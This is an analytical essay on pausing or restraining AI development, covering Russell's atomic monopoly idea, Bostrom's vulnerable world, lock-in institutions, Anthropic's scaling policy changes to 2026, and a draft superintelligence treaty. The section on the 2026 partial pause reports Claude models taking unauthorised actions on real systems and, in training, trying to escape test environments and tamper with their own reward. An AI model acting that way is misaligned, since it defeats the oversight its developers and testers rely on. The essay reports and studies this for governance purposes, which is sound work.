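The United States could have tried to impose control by force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested this within weeks of Hiroshima, in an essay quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI policy. Russell wanted an international authority with sole power to make atomic bombs. To create it, he thought the United States should use its temporary superiority to insist that other countries disarm or become close military allies. If this took one or two wars, he expected them to be short.

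Albert Einstein disagreed. He thought that forcing a Soviet surrender would require a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and that even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the Americans policing the Soviet Union for generations. The United States held its monopoly for four years without using it to gain control of any other country's atomic programme.

In the AI version of Russell's idea, one state, company or coalition gets so far ahead that no rival can resist it, then uses its systems to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Convergence Analysis calls the result an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's term for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. The group presents it as a "theory of victory", meaning a secure final state and a plausible way to reach it. The leader could impose the leviathan alone, or several powers could create it together. Either way, it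 would be a singleton, at least on the questions it was built to settle.

In one respect, an AI monopoly looks harder than the 1946 atomic plan. An atomic bomb does not develop aims of its own, so the Americans could build up their lead without fear of losing control of the weapon. A developer that races ahead to stop dangerous AI may have to build dangerous AI first.

Convergence Analysis suggests that a leviathan is not worth building if the first such system is more likely to have harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of harmful goals and a moratorium has a 20% chance of success. By this test, the leviathan should not be built, even though it has a 70% chance of working and the moratorium only 20%. If all failures are equally bad, the 30% should be compared with the moratorium's 80% chance of failure.

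But even a leviathan that obeys its makers could turn out badly, because they might abuse it. If the chance of abuse is 75%, the leviathan ends well only 17.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.25), and the moratorium becomes the better option. So the case for a leviathan depends on who would own it as well as on whether engineers can control it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for having such a power is in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

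The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but this is partly luck. Physicists who studied the splitting of the atom could not have known in advance that a bomb would need rare materials and huge factories. Nature might have allowed people to make one at home from glass, metal and a battery.
2. Some people would use such a weapon. If only one adult in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world with five billion adults would contain 500 of them. Police who caught 99% would still miss five.
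3. States can be dangerous too. A weapon that made it safe to strike first could push two frightened governments into war even if neither wanted one.
4. Humanity can invent things but cannot uninvent them, and nobody can reliably recognise a black ball before drawing it.
5. The world now has little ability to prevent crimes by individuals before they happen, little ability to make states cooperate, and people with a very wide range of motives. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition".
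6. If technology keeps advancing while this condition lasts, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing the world as a whole. The first two could help, but they would have to work almost perfectly. General protection against black balls therefore seems to need the last two, which together come close to a singleton with worldwide surveillance.

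Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and acknowledges that the remedies could themselves lead to tyranny. The argument is weaker for AI than for a bomb made at home, as long as frontier training needs data centres that inspectors can find. It also does not show that the power should belong to whoever wins a race, since an authority created by treaty would satisfy it equally well.

### Pausing once one power dominates

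Some advocates of a pause think a single dominant power is likely to emerge, whether or not that is desirable. They doubt that rival states can keep improving their AI forever without one gaining a decisive advantage. The rivalry might end in a treaty, a war or a takeover by AI, but in each case someone would end up with a monopoly on serious weapons. These advocates would prefer to pause much earlier. If that fails, they want the winner to pause AI development at that point, because it would no longer have a rival to justify racing to superintelligence.

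They add that keeping the peace is an easier job for AI than building its successors. Many systems about as capable as human experts might be enough to watch for secret weapons and training runs. People would have to trust them with that task, but not with designing minds that no human could understand.

Russell's record gives reason to doubt this kind of forecast. In 1951 he predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseen happened, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed, or one government would hold all the major weapons. He expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had enough bombs. Neither the war nor any of the three outcomes occurred. Both sides came to believe that they could not win such a war, neither found a reliable defence against missiles, and in 1972 they agreed to limit the defences they had.

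Defenders of the forecast reply that weapons technology happened to slow down, and that AI will speed it up again. They may be right, but hydrogen bombs became far more powerful than the bombs of 1951 without upsetting the balance. The end of the Cold War also gives the forecast little support. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet it could not safely have used force to stop a nuclear-armed China from developing a technology. People may also expect one power to win because a single ruler is easier to imagine than a lasting balance among many.

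Critics also object to the timing. They argue that a pause now is simpler to explain and does not require anyone to win the race first. By the time AI systems can enforce a world order, people may no longer decide whether development continues. The winner would have lost its best excuse for racing but would keep its other motives, and it would be rich, confident and surrounded by experts whose methods had just succeeded.

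### How an institution could last for millions of years

If the winner did pause, it might be able to stay in power indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim only that such an institution would be feasible, not that anyone will build one.

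The first requirement is to preserve the goals. Laws and scriptures leave gaps, and later readers fill them as they please. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understands what the founders wanted and can judge new cases. Digital copies need not decay. If three copies of a record each have an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, the majority is wrong there only about 0.03% of the time, and with eleven copies, less than one time in two billion.

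The institution must also keep its staff loyal. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI systems could do all the work if researchers first learn how to give them the intended goals. Experience might still change those goals. The institution could then start an unaltered copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask for its judgement. It could also reset its AI workers regularly, or let many of them vote. Like the spare copies, voting removes random errors, but it does not help if every system has the same flaw.

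Finally, the institution has to survive attack. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Its AI workforce could then outnumber any opposition and watch everyone closely enough to prevent a rebellion or a rival army.

Past regimes fell because foreigners invaded, rulers died, subjects rebelled or new technology changed what people valued. Such an institution would have no foreign rivals, and its officials would not age. Finnveden and colleagues consider the parts of their argument about storage and defence solid but are less certain that AI systems would stay faithful. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society that accepted complete stagnation could achieve it.

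A power that enforces a pause on AI would already have much of what this requires, including military dominance and worldwide monitoring. The pause itself would also hold back one of the main causes of regime collapse in the past. A temporary restraint could become lock-in without anyone choosing permanence at the start, through a series of extensions that each looked reasonable. An institution could make itself secure for a few decades, then use those decades to become secure for a few centuries, and so on.

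### Can the enforcer be bound?

A ruler usually keeps a promise to step down because someone can punish a refusal. Soldiers may disobey, officials may resign and neighbouring states may intervene. An enforcer with a loyal AI workforce and no military rival would face none of these pressures, so its founders would have to build in limits before giving it power.

One version of the plan to pause after dominance sets the dates in advance. It would allow the next increase in AI capability after 100 years and send the first ship to settle another star after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against it. This default puts the burden on those who want to extend the pause. But it has the same weakness as any fixed expiry date, and the enforcer would probably count the votes.

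The founders could instead give several powers a say in ending the restraint, but the voting rule would then matter a great deal. Suppose each of five powers has an independent 10% chance in any year of wanting to end it. If any one of them can end it alone, the restraint has a 41% chance of ending in the first year. If at least three must agree, the chance is a little under 1%, and if all five must agree, it is one in 100,000. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a badly chosen rule could make the restraint either useless or practically permanent.

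Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also think that rival states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. This would address the Soviet complaint of 1946, because the systems would carry out the last step when the agreed condition was met, and no party would have to trust another to do it. But each party would first have to check that the others had not hidden a different goal in the design, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

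The economist Samuel Hammond prefers a "bounded leviathan" that humans continue to control. Convergence Analysis notes that malicious or foolish people could use those controls to weaken the restraint or use it for their own ends. The founders could reduce this danger by dividing the controls among several countries, as the consultants of 1946 wanted to divide the atomic plants. But a share large enough for a country to resist the central authority might also be large enough for it to restart the AI race.

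The remaining option is to give the enforcer less power. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws on the Baruch Plan to argue that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's uranium. It could not stop North Korea from building a bomb, but nobody has ever had to work out how to remove it from power.

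## One company's promise to pause: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

A company can restrain its own AI development without a treaty, but it can lift the restraint whenever it likes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise. Six months later it announced that it had paused part of its training anyway, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

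### If-then commitments

The 2023 promise was an if-then commitment. If a model shows capability X (the trigger condition), the developer halts development or deployment until safeguard Y (the release condition) is in place. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on such a rule, since it requires little of them until X appears.

In 2023 supporters of conditional pauses argued mainly with people who wanted an immediate halt to training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. The supporters gave an example threshold for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. Evaluators would break this into subtasks, such as renting a server. A developer would pause once a model could do 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability, and could continue only after showing that the risk would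 not arise.

The example leaves some margin for error. Suppose replication takes ten subtasks in a row. Even a model that succeeded at each subtask 80% of the time would complete all ten in only about 11% of attempts (0.8^10), if the steps were independent and it had one try at each. With two tries at each step, it would succeed at each one 96% of the time and complete all ten in about 66% of attempts. So the margin depends heavily on whether a failed step ends the attempt.

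Supporters gave several reasons for pausing only once a model reached the threshold. Safety researchers could first study more powerful models, and everyone would learn from using them. Political support for a pause would probably grow as the evidence became clearer, so a later pause might last longer. Waiting also meant that nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing.

An immediate pause is easier to explain and harder to game, and it doesn't depend on tests that might miss the dangerous moment. Supporters of a conditional pause replied that with a low enough threshold, tests would be very unlikely to miss it. Their answer on timing was weaker, since treaties take years to negotiate and testing a finished model comes too late to restrain its training.

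### The thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic called its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

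Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to define them as it learned more. The promise was therefore vaguest about the models most likely to need a pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some of the safeguards for higher levels to be beyond any single company, and had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

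Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its own. It kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would decide when stricter ones were due:

- Autonomous replication became a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt further tests and faster preparation, but no longer stricter safeguards automatically.
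- AI that could significantly advance AI development became a new threshold.
- Anthropic would no longer rely on tests chosen in advance. It would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- The longest interval between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six.

The third change made the policy stricter in one way and looser in another. With a fixed test, a developer can carry on until a model crosses the test's threshold, even if there are other signs of danger, whereas the new rule required Anthropic to argue that the model was safe. But outsiders can check a test result more easily than they can judge an argument, and Anthropic decided whether its own argument was good enough.

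Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. That May, the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. Anthropic could build these protections at reasonable cost, so it never had to show what it would do if it could not build a required safeguard.

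### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strong protections against the most capable models are now mostly in the second category, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Part of the reason is that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt,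 but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards looked unattainable. For the highest security level, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

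Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the world could be less safe than if nobody had paused. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

This could be true, but it doesn't follow from competition alone. Suppose two careless developers together create a 20% risk of catastrophe, while one careless developer racing a careful rival creates a 10% risk. A pause by one company would halve the risk, even though that company would lose the race. For the pause to make things worse, the loss of the company's safety research and its influence on others would have to add more than ten percentage points. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen",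 so it gave up the promise before anyone could see how rivals would respond to a pause.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | What ends a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | A strong argument, or the loss of its significant lead |
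| Every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that strong argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good | Matching the competitors |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | No delay promised |

A delay in the first situation can end because a rival has caught up, even if Anthropic's model is no safer than before. And Anthropic does not commit to delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic would reply that a delay there would only put the careless company in front.

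### The critics

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin objected to the loss of the unilateral commitments, the large amounts of computing power Anthropic uses to speed up AI research, and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

In a long reply, Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by example, and that it has far more influence when its models are among the best. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that the sacrifices were real but thinks that even the best available company may not be good enough.

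Amodei judges Anthropic largely by its effect on the rest of the industry, while Mowshowitz judges it largely by whether its own conduct is good enough given the danger. Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to Mowshowitz's standard, because the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did.

### The partial pause of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The outside organisation running the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking.

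According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. It didn't stop training as a whole.

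Anthropic was worried that flawed environments teach models to cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task, and training then strengthens whatever trick the model used. To see how far this could go, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several publicly released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspected that flaws of this kind contributed to the summer's incidents, but had not finished its investigation.

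Each activity restarted under different conditions. Internal tests resumed once a new classifier could detect an escape attempt, block it and alert a person. Outside testers had to agree to practices that included a sealed environment with no internet access by default and a supervised attempt by the model to escape before the real test. Most of the training resumed with a similar classifier. Some environments stayed closed until people could review them, and others were on hold until a better version of the classifier was ready. Anthropic described all this as the past month's work, so most of the paused training had probably resumed within about four weeks.

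The company had halted work on a smaller scale before. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It returned the faulty ones to use only after repairing them.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already paused some work over safety concerns. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and followed a break-in by its models at the AI company Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

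Anthropic announced its pause in response to its models' behaviour, without citing any threshold in the scaling policy, and worked out the release conditions as it went along. This shows that a frontier company will stop valuable work without a prior promise when it has found a fault it knows how to fix. It is much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year over a problem nobody can solve, which is the case the 2023 promise was meant for.

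### Who decides whether a condition is met

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

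The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, but the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. Anthropic can also commission reviews voluntarily.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the rules. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this should have triggered a duty to publish a discussion of the model's risks. The duty applies when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a much more capable model, so the dispute is about whether access for dozens of selected organisations counts as public. A regulator or court would normally settle such a question, but because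 the policy is voluntary, Anthropic settles it itself.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (harm from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The summary also describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. A company may therefore honestly report that a safeguard is in place when it isn't fully working.

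METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

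This is much less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. If the models are safe because they are limited, that reason for safety will disappear as they improve, and the company may not notice when it does. The review was also modest. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the company announced wider access for outside evaluators. They were not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither and they changed none of their conclusions.

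METR had better access for a later review, its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from models that speed up research, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to accelerate AI would defeat the purpose of the review. But without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment, as it previously had to trust Anthropic's.

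### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Critics of if-then commitments suspect that a company will always find a reason to raise the threshold when its models get close. Anthropic's record partly supports this suspicion. The company downgraded the autonomous replication threshold in 2024 and withdrew the general promise to pause in 2026. The July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fourth revision since February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes over the same period to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

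One proposal would take away this freedom by making the commitments retroactive. Developers would ask what they would have promised a few years ago, then act as if they had promised it. Someone writing in 2020 might well have said that companies should pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. So, on this view, companies should pause now, at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. The proposal would apply even if models had only nearly met the condition, because it holds that companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

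The reply is that early thresholds were often badly chosen. Anthropic says it picked autonomous replication in 2023 to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the level it had set did not call for ASL-3 protection. The retroactive version is even harder to apply, because someone writing the imaginary promise today can use hindsight to choose the condition that gives the answer they want. A person in 2020 might just as easily have proposed a pause when AI could hold a fluent conversation on any subject, and hardly anyone now thinks that ability was dangerous enough to justify one.

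Changing a threshold can be reasonable, as it was when NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. Anthropic's 2024 changes both tightened and loosened its policy, adding the threshold for AI research and downgrading the one for replication. The 2026 change is harder to defend in this way because the company had not found that the capabilities were harmless. It withdrew the promise because it could not tell whether they were dangerous, and because pausing alone seemed to have significant drawbacks and little effect.

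The evidence on automated research is no clearer. In February Anthropic rated the risk very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this rating. By August Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Models scored so highly that the tests could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. A company in this position has to choose new measures when it already knows roughly how its models would score on them.

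An outside body could approve any change to a threshold that models are close to reaching, and could see the unredacted evidence for the change. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting the trust.

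## A ban until conditions are met: the 2025 statement and a draft treaty

Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves, so campaigners have looked for restraints that would bind every developer. In 2023 they asked for a six-month pause. By 2025 they were asking for a prohibition that would last until scientists and the public agreed to lift it.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. According to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. More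 than 31,000 people signed the letter, but none of the leading companies paused.

The laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with outside experts, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter did not make finishing the protocols a condition for ending the pause. Six months was also optimistic. The letter cited gain-of-function research as a precedent, and the US government had taken more than three years to write a policy on that research, after expecting to finish in nine months.

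The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the same institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban with no fixed period. The ban would last until there is a scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. It asks for much less restraint than the 2023 letter did, because companies could keep training larger models as long as none of them was superintelligent.

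It is hard to know when a model would count as superintelligence. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the Future of Life Institute's announcement says "most". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of these tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is fair if developers can meet the conditions, and whether they can depends on how the conditions are measured.

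### Measuring consensus and consent

Surveys of researchers are one way to measure scientific consensus. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at the main AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If governments defined consensus as nine in ten researchers putting that chance below 1%, the 2023 result would fall far short. But a later survey might meet that threshold because worried researchers had left the field, even if AI had become no safer.

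The 2025 statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will" be safe, while *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, requires agreement only that it "can" be. Scientists could agree that it can be safe if they had a method that works in the laboratory. To agree that it will be safe, they would also have to predict that companies under pressure from competitors would use the method properly.

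The institute addressed public consent with a poll of Americans, published with the statement. In the poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because the other 95% may include people who want a race with rules or have no opinion about racing.

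The 64% made their view depend on what scientists conclude. Once the first condition was met, many of them might drop their objection without considering other issues, such as losing their jobs. The public condition would add something only if pollsters or governments asked people about superintelligence itself after the scientists had reached their conclusion.

The campaign reached the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) called for limits on recursive self-improvement. This may be easier to regulate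 than superintelligence, because officials can ask a company how much of its research is automated, while nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists. Officials would still have to decide how much automation to allow.

### The draft treaty: who decides, and what they limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of MIRI draft a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, to show how a prohibition might work. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and they describe most of its numbers as guesses.

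Under Article I, members may not build superintelligence, let anyone in their territory build it, or obstruct reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the article also presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

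Article III puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each has a veto. A technical body does the daily work, and in an emergency it can change the limits for thirty days before it needs the council's agreement. The council can admit more countries, but ordinary members have no vote on the rules.

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for this. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. France or India might still object to limits that the United States and China could change without them. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. The commentary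 suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty.

Article IV limits training compute, which it counts in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations involved in training a model.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | New model, from scratch | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free |
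| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. The low ceiling leaves a margin for error and for improvements in algorithms.

Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the treaty uses as its unit of computing power. At the commentary's assumed speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second per chip, the run takes just under six days (5 × 10^23 ÷ 10^18 = 500,000 seconds).

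The training run needs approval, which could easily take longer than the training itself. The company's government first sends the technical body a report with all the code and training data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and each must agree in writing before training starts. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, pause the run if the model behaves worryingly, and test the finished model.

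The treaty would forbid the company from spending the same 5 × 10^23 FLOP on improving a model it already had, because that is five times the limit for further training. The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, unless the United States or China objects.

The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and would prohibit only large improvements to them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would have been unenforceable.

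This assumes that running existing models cannot bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues thought so in August 2025, but METR's November 2026 review of how much Anthropic's models speed up research now makes it doubtful. If governments signed the treaty today, inspectors would probably have to monitor what existing models were working on, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

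### Chips, research and penalties

Articles V to VII cover the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. Members have 120 days to find these clusters and register their chips, and must then update the register every 90 days. Owners keep their property, but they must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and cannot destroy any, even broken ones, without supervision.

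Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. Members could buy chips from one another but would not normally sell them to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join.

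The inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables is one simple safeguard. Inspectors could also measure a site's power use, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off.

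Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because better algorithms could otherwise replace the larger training runs that the treaty bans. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this work under monitoring and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but work on particular applications such as drug discovery would remain legal.

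To check this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could feasibly monitor that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them could develop a new approach on ordinary computers without attracting attention.

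Under Article X, whistleblowers and their families can claim asylum in member countries. A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council approves inspections by consensus, and at first the United States and China are its only members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would have its own intelligence services and all of the technical body's data, which might raise a suspicion without settling it.

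A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, make the member give up chips, or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, respond with cyberattacks, seizures of chips or military strikes on data centres.

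These "protective actions" can target members and non-members alike. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members agree not to retaliate. Non-members have made no such promise, and a member whose data centre has been attacked may not keep it. The threat is least believable against the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and are the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

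The last three articles cover reviews, amendments and withdrawal, and none of them states when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues discuss this only in the accompanying paper. They suggest that governments might wait for:

- researchers with a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend)
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
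- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single, cautious AI project under global monitoring

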